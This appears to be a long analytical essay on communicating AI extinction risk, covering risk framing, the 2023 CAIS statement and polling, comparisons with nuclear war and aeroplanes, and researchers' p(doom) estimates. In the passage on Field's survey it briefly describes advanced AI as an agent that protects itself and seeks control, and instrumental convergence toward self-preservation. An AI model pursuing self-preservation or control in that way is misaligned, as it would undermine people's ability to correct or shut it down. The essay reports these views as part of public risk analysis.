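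Absolute figures can mislead too. In 1993, a parasite in Milwaukee's water supply made many people ill. The city then spent $89 million on its waterworks, partly so that they would remove 99.999% of the parasite instead of about 99%. Bartels treats this as a very small absolute improvement that people valued because it came close to solving the whole problem. But cutting the share of the parasite that got through from about 1% to 0.001% was a thousandfold reduction, and residents who had just lived through an outbreak had good reason to care about it.

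### One policy in four wordings

Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and that a new law would lower it to 9%. The 10% is only an assumption here, and people disagree widely about the true figure. In a world of eight billion people, the expected number of deaths falls from

0.10 × 8 billion = 800 million

to

0.09 × 8 billion = 720 million,

a difference of 80 million. A supporter of the law could describe its effect in at least four ways.

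| Wording | What the research predicts | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the risk by one percentage point | Weak, because the number is small | Sounds trivial to someone who forgets that the outcome is extinction |
| Removes a tenth of the risk | Stronger than one percentage point | Hides the starting risk |
| Lowers the risk from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 11 | Probably weak, because the two look alike | Little, apart from the rounding |
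| Averts 80 million expected deaths | Unclear | Sounds like a forecast that 80 million people will survive |

The medical evidence gives the clearest prediction, that "a tenth of the risk" will persuade more people than "one percentage point". But a reduction from 0.010% to 0.009% also removes a tenth of the risk, and would avert only 80,000 expected deaths. A supporter who leaves out the starting risk can fairly be accused of misleading people, especially if most of the audience would have guessed a risk much lower than 10%. "Cuts the risk by 10%" is worse, because a listener who has just heard that the risk is 10% may think the law removes all of it.

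The prediction for "1 in 10 to 1 in 11" comes from research on gambling and disease. *The influence of the ratio bias phenomenon* (Pinto-Prades, Martinez-Perez and Abellán-Perpiñán, 2006) describes people's tendency to focus on the top number of a ratio and neglect the bottom one. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean, and 61% chose a bowl with nine red beans out of 100 over a bowl with one out of 10. The top number is the same in "1 in 10" and "1 in 11", so a reader who focuses on it may see no improvement. "From 1,000 in 10,000 to 900 in 10,000" describes the same law and would probably seem more impressive.

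There are conflicting predictions about how readers will react to the 80 million figure. Readers who look only at the count may find it enormous, although psychic numbing means 80 million deaths are unlikely to feel ten times as bad as eight million. Readers who compare the count with the world's population will see 1%, and those who compare it with the 800 million expected deaths will see a tenth. In Baron's second experiment, it made no difference whether people saw a percentage or a number of lives, so the wording may not matter much here either.

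The 80 million figure is also the easiest of the four to misunderstand. If doctors give 10,000 patients a drug that lowers the risk of death by one percentage point, about 100 fewer of them will die, and researchers can check this by counting deaths. But there is only one humanity, and it either goes extinct or survives, so there is no outcome in which the law saves 80 million people and the rest die. Expected deaths are useful for comparing policies, but a campaigner who drops the word "expected" makes a false claim.

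The easiest short version to defend is probably "lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, which is a tenth of it". It gives both the relative and the absolute change, and readers can see at once which assumption to question.

### Everyone at risk, a small part of the solution

None of these experiments used a message about AI, so any lesson for AI warnings is an inference. They also mostly varied the share of people a programme would save, not the share a danger would kill. "Everyone could die" plausibly gains force from being the largest possible share, but the evidence for that is indirect.

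A share of a population doesn't show how large the population is. Human extinction would kill 100% of a population, but so would a landslide that killed all 200 people in a village. Someone who responded only to shares would find the two disasters equally bad, so a campaigner who wants people to see extinction as worse still has to convey the number of people who would die, or the loss of the future.

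The inference is stronger for solutions, because most of the experiments were about programmes that solve part of a problem. A law that lowers the risk from 10% to 9% leaves nine-tenths of the risk in place, much like a plane delivering water that meets another 2% of a huge camp's needs. People may well support such a law less than one that completely solves a smaller problem.

A supporter could respond by choosing a smaller reference group. Suppose that one of the ten percentage points comes from criminals who steal powerful AI systems, and that a security law would end such thefts. The supporter could say that the law removes all of the extinction risk from stolen AI. This is true, and it resembles saying that a road programme saved 25 of 25 people, the programme favoured by most people with a preference. But Jenni and Loewenstein point out that the choice of reference group is often arbitrary,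 and they doubt that it should affect public policy. The supporter should at least add that theft accounts for a tenth of the total risk.

A supporter would probably gain little by presenting the law as one of the last steps towards solving the problem. Students in the water-plane experiment rated the benefit slightly higher when a camp was already meeting much of its need (5.73 against 5.27 out of 8), but they were no more willing to send the plane. It would also be hard to honestly call the law a last step when it leaves a 9% chance of extinction.

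The best wording may depend on who is choosing. A voter who reads about one law has nothing to compare 80 million expected deaths with, so "a tenth of the risk" should be easier to judge. Members of a budget committee who compare several programmes can make more use of counts, provided the counts are calculated the same way for every programme. A campaign group could test both predictions by randomly assigning people to read one of the four wordings, and asking another group to choose between two laws side by side.

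## Comparisons with nuclear war, pandemics and everyday dangers

Few people can picture 80 million expected deaths, so warnings about AI often compare it to a danger the audience already knows. The phrase "on the scale of nuclear war" gives a rough size without any arithmetic. Such comparisons also suggest how to respond. Nuclear weapons bring to mind treaties, inspections and perhaps mass protest such as the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, while pandemics suggest preparing before the first case. People who take the other danger seriously may then take AI risk more seriously too.

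Comparisons have a drawback because they prompt people to rank the two dangers. Someone who would have accepted that AI is dangerous may deny that it is as dangerous as nuclear war, which turns the conversation to nuclear war.

### The statement of May 2023

The best-known comparison is in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". In the preamble, the organizers wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might overcome this.

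Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award for computer science, signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders. Specialists in other global dangers also signed, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and the climate scientist Alan Robock. A comparison with nuclear war is easier to believe when someone who has worked on disarmament endorses it.

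Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, cited nuclear war in the organization's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) as proof that countries can cooperate to reduce a shared risk. He also cited pandemics, which he said few people had thought about before COVID-19, as a reason to set up institutions early.

The signatories compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war only as a priority, but the press release and some news coverage made stronger claims. The press release's headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* reported that the statement called for treating AI "just as seriously" as either danger.

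A comparison can also make extinction sound smaller than it is. People who hear "pandemic" today probably think of COVID-19, which the great majority of people survived.

### Agreement and objections

In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023) estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement in early June 2023 and 26% disagreed. They surveyed 2,407 people for Rethink Priorities, a research organization, and adjusted the results to match the American population. But 68% said that they worried about AI's negative effects only a little in daily life, or not at all. Elsey and Moss also warned that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies that would make AI a comparable priority.

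Other pollsters have used the same sentence, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) collects some of their results. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Kestin and Soares also put the sentence to people who came to hear Soares discuss his book at Harvard in March 2026. Of the 89 who answered both before and after the event, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards, as might be expected of people who chose to attend a talk about AI killing everyone. These groups differ too much to show a trend. Even the two national polls, about a month apart, differ by 11 percentage points.

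To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. Researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
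| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

These percentages are shares of the people who disagreed with the statement. The 23.4% who rejected the idea of extinction come to about 80 people, or 7% of everyone surveyed. Others may have doubted it too but given a different reason for disagreeing, or agreed with the statement anyway.

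Many of those who put other priorities first were clearly reacting to the comparison with nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Another thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and a third accepted that AI "isn't inherently good" but called it unfair to put it on the same scale as world crises. Moss, who wrote up the results, pointed out that "alongside" could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs to roughly the same class of problem, or only that it should be somewhere on governments' list of priorities. Many respondents objected to the first meaning, though signatories needed to believe only the last.

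Some people would still have raised objections of this kind if the statement had left out nuclear war and pandemics. Many brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention, and the phrase "global priority" itself encourages ranking. As Moss acknowledged, people can also be wrong about their own reasons. We also don't know whether the comparison made anyone less worried.

Young people may be especially hard to persuade with this comparison. Elsey and Moss found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24. In the follow-up survey, 43.3% of the younger half of those who disagreed mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Moss suggested this was because many answers concerned climate change and other progressive causes, but he found the difference while exploring the data and wanted a larger study to confirm it.

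People who commented on Moss's results disagreed about whether adding climate change to the statement would have helped. One said its absence was probably the statement's biggest problem, because it made the statement look right-wing. Another expected that mentioning it would annoy the right, and also people on the left who thought the comparison belittled climate change.

### Which dangers people think of first

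The British public thinks of the dangers usually compared with AI far more readily than it thinks of AI itself. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. The table compares their answers with those from a 2023 YouGov poll, in which people chose up to three causes from a list.

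| Cause of extinction | Unprompted, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nuclear war may look less prominent in the unprompted answers only because many people just wrote "war". The figure is 75% when all answers about war and weapons of mass destruction are counted together.

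AI did better on the list, even though people who chose from the list seem to have picked fewer causes each. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may find extinction from AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or may think of it but fear looking silly. If either is right, mentioning AI alongside nuclear war could help by making AI an acceptable worry.

When a question allows only three answers, naming one danger can also mean leaving out another. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI, which puzzled the researchers because the party's manifesto hadn't raised the issue. One possible reason is that these voters named climate change much less often and so had an answer left for AI.

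A newer American figure is much higher. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has asked a similar open question since December 2022. It first found that about 7% of Americans named AI, but in a later round with 300 participants, 24% did. The later result has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the rise is too large to be chance alone. However, the participants were people who take paid surveys online, and they may hear more about AI than most.

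In a poll of 3,008 American voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Public concern about the familiar dangers also changes over time. In January 2022, 43% of Britons told YouGov that nuclear war was among the most likely causes of extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, that share rose to 61%, while the share naming climate change stayed at about 41%. The fear evoked by comparing AI to nuclear war therefore depends on the news, and during a nuclear crisis the comparison may be both more frightening and harder to accept.

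### Research on risk comparisons

In 2023, Rethink Priorities called for experiments comparing messages about AI that mention other dangers with messages that don't. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest evidence comes from research on communicating the risks of factories, asbestos and radiation, where the speaker usually wants to make the risk look small.

Covello, Sandman and Slovic wrote the standard advice in 1988, in a manual for managers of chemical plants. In the chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, they sorted comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable a suspicious community would find them, from most to least. They based the ranking on experience. The last column of the table shows what each rank might look like for AI.

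| Rank | Kinds of comparison | Possible example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time, against a standard, or as someone else estimates it | "I say 10%, but the median researcher in one survey said 5%" |
| 2 | Acting against not acting, or one solution against another | "10% without the law, 9% with it" |
| 3 | An average against a peak, or one source of a harm against all sources | "Stolen AI systems account for a tenth of the risk" |
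| 4 | Risk against cost or benefit, or another cause of the same harm | "AI is likelier than an asteroid to wipe us out" |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | "You wouldn't board a plane this dangerous" |

Nuclear war is arguably another cause of the same harm, so the Center for AI Safety's comparison would belong in the fourth rank at best. The manual's classic example of the fifth rank is a manager who tells a public meeting that his factory's emissions are less risky than driving to the meeting. People hear this as a claim that anyone who drives has lost the right to object. But they chose to drive, are used to it and control the car, and none of this is true of the emissions.

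Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four groups of people to judge 14 of the manual's example statements. Their judgments did not correlate with the manual's seemingly sensible ranking. Two of the manual's three authors replied in Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*. They admitted they were surprised that people had rated comparisons of unrelated risks fairly well. But they objected that Roth's participants had imagined advising a manager in a calm town, and they expected such comparisons to do worse in an angry one.

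*Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (Johnson, 2003) tested that objection on more than 200 New Jersey residents. The ranking failed again, in both a calm town and an angry one. People's preferences also varied so widely that no single ranking could have suited them all. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, researchers compared the cancer risk from radiation with the risk from smoking, a comparison the manual would have discouraged. According to *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides*, it improved people's understanding and did not make them distrust the information.

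So there is little basis for a rule against comparing AI with unrelated dangers. The complaints that Rethink Priorities collected don't contradict this, because it analysed only the answers of people who had disagreed with the statement. That would leave out anyone who found the comparison helpful.

To test whether a comparison changes how large a risk seems, Slovic and colleagues asked 117 people to act as jurors in an imaginary trial of a company that had supplied asbestos to a school. Everyone read that three years at the school added a lifetime risk of 0.23 deaths per million. Some also saw a defence expert's reassuring testimony and a table that listed 4 deaths per million from living in a brick house, 11 from eating peanut butter every day and 88,000 from smoking. Others saw the same table and testimony, then a critic's argument that accepting one risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept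 a smaller one, and that the children had no choice about going to school.

| What jurors saw | Jurors | Average perceived risk (1–7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk figure only | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure, the comparisons and the expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| All of that and the critic | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The critic's short statement cancelled the whole effect. This was a small experiment on an artificial trial, and comparisons don't always have an effect. *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (Johnson, 2004) found that 303 New Jersey residents rated a factory manager's comparisons favourably but did not significantly lower their estimates of the factory's risk. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that, during the pandemic, people who saw their risk from the virus beside the risk from seasonal flu were no more concerned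 about COVID-19 relative to flu than people who saw only their COVID-19 risk.

Critics nearly always challenge warnings about AI, and someone will point out that nuclear weapons have killed people, whereas superintelligence does not exist. If the asbestos result also holds for AI, a comparison that works well in a leaflet may have no effect in a televised debate.

### An aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing

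A popular comparison likens building more powerful AI to boarding an aeroplane whose engineers put its chance of crashing at 10%, a figure that echoes a survey of AI researchers. Almost everyone says they would not board. They are then supposed to conclude that humanity should not build more powerful AI at that level of risk.

The campaigner reverses the plant manager's argument that people who accept driving should also accept the factory, saying instead that people who would refuse to board the plane should also refuse the AI. Both arguments hold only if the two risks being compared are alike in the ways that affect whether a risk is acceptable.

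One difference is that a plane passenger can avoid the danger by choosing not to board, whereas nobody can escape the risk from AI by refusing to use a chatbot. The comparison is too mild in this respect, and a closer one would have somebody else putting your family on the plane. But the difference also makes the campaigner's conclusion harder to act on, because stopping AI development would take many companies and governments, any of which might carry on without the rest, while a passenger can decide alone to stay off a plane.

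The two probabilities also come from different sources. Airlines and regulators can estimate a plane's crash risk by counting flights and crashes. There are no past superintelligences to count, so the 10% for AI is a judgment, and another expert may honestly say 1% or 50%. The comparison can still work, because most people would refuse to board an untested plane if its designers had only a hunch that it might crash. The difference weakens the comparison more when the campaigner presents 10% as an established fact.

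Whether to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing depends partly on the benefit of the trip. A passenger who refuses a holiday flight loses a holiday and can usually take another flight. Supporters of AI think it could cure diseases, and some people may have no other chance of a cure. Suppose a sick man has a 30% chance of dying unless he reaches a hospital that is certain to cure him. He should board the plane, because that lowers his risk to 10%. Someone who expects that much from AI can refuse the holiday flight and still favour building AI. But the sick man risks only his own life and those of passengers who chose to fly, whereas AI developers would be risking everyone's, including people who expect to gain nothing from it. A plane crash also understates the loss, because the dead would include everyone on the ground.

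A campaigner could answer that the comparison is only meant to show how big 10% is, because people who hear "10%" may think of a 10% discount and dismiss it. Slovic and colleagues give this defence some support. They agreed with Roth's team that the manual's comparison of unrelated risks may have done well because the manager said he only wanted to convey the size of the risk, and did not claim that people should accept it.

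Johnson's 2004 study casts some doubt on how much such modesty matters. Participants who read comparisons ending with "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you" rated them no worse than participants who didn't see that sentence. Both groups were equally likely to think the manager was trying to persuade them to accept the risk.

The wording of the aeroplane comparison also makes this defence hard to believe. The question "Would you board?" calls for a decision. *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* (Sandman, 1993) advises speakers to check whether they are trying to settle in advance what risk people should accept. A campaigner who wanted to convey only the size of 10% could say that it is slightly less likely than rolling a total of five with two dice, which would frighten hardly anyone.

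## Probabilities of extinction and the difficulty of checking them

The 10% in the aeroplane comparison is an example of p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Estimates range from effectively zero, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (both cited in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Each figure is a personal judgment, so a reader needs to know who gave it and what question they were answering.

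### Where the 10% comes from

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The Hungarian business article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues, and that about 10% replied. AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

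AI Impacts asked this question in three slightly different ways. Across all three versions, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The popular claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction is close to this result but leaves out disempowerment. The 51% could include researchers who expect AI to take power from humanity but leave everyone alive.

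That 51% is about 760 people, fewer than 4% of those invited. The others may be more worried or less worried. People who fear AI, for example, may be keener to fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

Campaigners were already making this claim in 2023, when it had much weaker support. It rested on one question in a survey that ran from June to August 2022 (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 162 people estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction or disempowerment, and that their median answer was 10%. "Half of AI researchers" therefore meant about 81 people. Another 149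 people answered a question about AI advances in general, and their median was 5%, so anyone who quoted the 10% was choosing the higher of two results.

The table shows the results for each version in 2022 and 2023. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and nobody answered more than one version.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
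| Human inability to control advanced AI | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

The median for AI advances in general doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and December 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Respondents tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a small share of answers change. Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents had already answered at least 10% in 2023.

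The choice between mean and median also makes a large difference. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, the same figures as in the 2023 survey. A campaigner can honestly quote the mean and a sceptic can honestly quote the median, but the public may think they are citing different surveys.

### How the question changes the answer

In both years, the median probability given for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind. This is odd, because the first outcome is one case of the second and so can't be more probable. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version of the question. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

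Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how AI Impacts framed these questions. The result for loss of control gives that criticism some support, though the medians stayed between 5% and 10% in every version.

Other answers in the same surveys depended far more on wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when it would be possible to automate every occupation. Although these sound like nearly the same event, respondents in the latest round gave a 50% chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098.

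Members of the public may be even easier to sway. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways and got answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, roughly the difference between 10% and one in ten million. The graduates gave much lower estimates when the question included the odds of improbable events as examples. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers' answers would vary as much, partly because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates.

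### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning, about a tenth of those invited, to find out why experts' views of the risk differ so much. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool, thought that others overstated catastrophic risks and tended to believe that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. The other expected advanced AI to act as an agent that protects itself and seeks control. If someone who sees AI as a tool puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who sees it as an agent puts it at 50%, the average is about 25%, which matches neither person's estimate.

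The least worried people in Field's survey also knew the least about AI safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that better communication should begin by explaining such concepts. That may be right, but the correlation doesn't show that reading about these concepts causes worry, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about them. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, about ten people, and most of them came from one fellowship programme.

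Despite these differences, 77% of the sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A campaigner who wants experts to endorse a message may do better with a statement like that than with a probability of extinction.

Forecasting skill is also relevant, alongside knowledge of AI. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, reported on a tournament in which superforecasters and experts on various dangers estimated existential risks and tried to persuade each other. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the experts' estimates of the risk from AI were roughly ten times higher than the superforecasters'.

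It isn't obvious which group deserves more trust, and neither has a record of predicting extinctions. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolve within months or a few years. AI researchers know the technology but have no known special skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge about their own respondents.

### Estimates from inside the AI companies

Hubinger gave his estimate on X after his colleague Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the leading AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Hubinger supported Coxon, writing "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" before giving his figure for the next decade.

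Coxon had spoken of "the end of the decade", while Hubinger's decade ends in September 2036, and some writers mixed up the two deadlines. The summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's deadline as "this decade", although the article itself gets it right. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post correctly but then restates it as a chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Applying the same 10% to the period up to the end of 2030 raises the yearly risk from about 1.05% to about 2.4%.

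Several other insiders gave estimates around the same time. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* adds Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who considers his own figure absurdly high. The table also includes a result from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, as reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*.

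| Whose estimate | Event | Probability | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Next decade | None stated |
| Nanda | Human extinction | At least 10% | None reported | None reported |
| Irving | Human extinction | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
| Williams | Human extinction | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
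| 272 experts | Mass casualties or losses above $100 billion from dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | By 2030 | None reported |

These figures can't be meaningfully ranked from 10% to 70% because they don't all cover the same period or the same event. Williams's estimate corresponds to a risk of about 33% a year and Hubinger's to at least 1.05% a year, a much wider gap than the one between 70% and 10%. Irving's estimate has no time span, so it can't be converted to an annual risk. The 272 experts were estimating an event much less severe than extinction, so someone could accept their 21.5% and still think extinction is almost impossible.

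The insiders are also not representative of their colleagues. Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in interviews with Palisade Research, a nonprofit that acknowledges it approached people through its own contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number of safety staff.

Williams's condition matters as much as his number. Consider a researcher who thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will restrain AI, leaving a 1% risk of extinction, and a 20% chance that they won't, leaving a 40% risk. Her overall estimate is

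0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 40% = 8.8%.

A forecaster whose p(doom) is about 9% only because she assumes that regulation is likely can honestly give a reporter that number. A politician may then argue that 9% is too low to justify regulation. One reader made a similar point in a comment on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, saying that some optimistic forecasts surely assume that governments will ban or curb the technology.

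### What a safe decade would prove

Suppose that Anna puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% per decade and Ben puts it at 1%. If humanity survives the next ten years, both can say that they expected this. Anna gave survival a probability of 0.90 and Ben gave it 0.99. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says that an observer should update the odds that Anna's figure is right and Ben's is wrong as follows:

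new odds = old odds × 0.90 / 0.99 ≈ old odds × 0.91.

An observer who initially gave each a 50% chance of being right would now give Anna 47.6%. If the risk stayed constant and no other evidence distinguished them, the odds that Anna is right would fall to one to ten after about 24 safe decades. Extinction would multiply the odds in Anna's favour by ten, but nobody would survive to use that evidence.

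Probabilities of rain are easy to check, unlike probabilities of extinction. Over 1,000 days with a 10% chance of rain, it should rain on about 100, and over 1,000 days with a 1% chance, on about ten. Anyone who records the forecasts and the weather can find out which forecaster is more accurate.

Bolder predictions are easier to check. Three safe years would multiply the odds favoring Williams's estimate over Ben's by about 0.30, which would count seriously against Williams. But his estimate assumes that governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. If either happens, survival no longer tests it. Anna's forecast has a similar problem, because her warning might persuade people to make AI safer.

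Researchers can at least test forecasters on nearer-term questions. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and later measures the accuracy of those predictions. Someone who has correctly predicted the pace of progress deserves more careful attention, but may still be wrong about what a far more capable AI would do.

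Anna and Ben could also predict smaller events on the way to a catastrophe. Suppose Anna says that a certain kind of serious AI accident is 60% likely within three years, and Ben says 20%. If such an accident happened in that time, it would triple the odds in Anna's favour, which is much stronger evidence than a safe decade would provide. When a warning includes such predictions, critics can check them before any catastrophe happens.

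### The dispute over using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too poorly grounded to guide policy. Superintelligence has no reference class, meaning a set of similar cases like the thousands of houses an insurer uses to estimate the risk of a fire. There is also no tested theory of how superintelligent AI would behave, comparable to the theory of motion astronomers use to calculate the risk from an asteroid. That leaves personal judgment. It is most useful when a forecaster is known to be calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, but no one has such a record for extinction.

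Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the predictions themselves. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says that scientific claims must be falsifiable to avoid resembling religious arguments. Each safe decade counts slightly against Anna's forecast, so it isn't quite unfalsifiable, but Khlaaf is right that critics have little to test. Shendruk objects that the 10% sounds scientific and so gives authority to a claim with no data behind it.

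One reply is that an estimate of risk is still a judgment when it is stated without a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This wording has no more data behind it than "10%", though it may sound more modest, and a reader can't tell whether it means 1% or 40%. In the 1950s, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had written together, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

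Vague words have the advantage that nobody mistakes them for a measurement, but they also hide disagreement. Hubinger and a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.5% could both call it "meaningful" and never find out that their estimates differ by a factor of at least 20.

In a different reply, *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100. Nobody had run large statistical trials, and Price thinks risk managers often have to use rough, contested estimates.

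The shuttle is a weaker precedent for AI than it first seems, because NASA kept flying it and the flights tested the risk estimates. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million, so the engineers were much closer to the truth. Estimates of the risk of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once.

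Price suggests that the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, might be a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI. Suppose that a minister is 99.9% sure that Hubinger is wrong and that the true risk is zero. The remaining 0.1% still leaves her with a risk of

0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times Price's limit. She can't dismiss the danger merely by being fairly confident that it doesn't exist. The limit itself is hard to defend, however, since one flight and ten years of AI development aren't comparable units. Exceeding it also tells her only that she should take the risk seriously, and not which law to pass.

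An obvious objection is that this reasoning would force us to take seriously any disaster someone can describe, if it is bad enough. Price answers that this doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. He relies on the kind of numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. But his argument works just as well if the true risk is 1%, so he depends on those numbers less than a campaigner who insists on 10%.

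Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents in the December 2024 survey gave a probability of 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Another reader commented that the disagreement hardly matters, because a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would call for very similar policies. That is plausible for cheap measures, such as funding more safety research, which 72% of the surveyed researchers favoured, but less so for a costly ban. The estimates show that many informed people don't consider the risk negligible, but they are too weak to support a policy that would be right at 10% and wrong at 5%.

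### How audiences read a probability

Campaigners may lose little trust by admitting uncertainty. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about topics such as global warming and immigration, with or without a statement of how uncertain the facts were. They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range.

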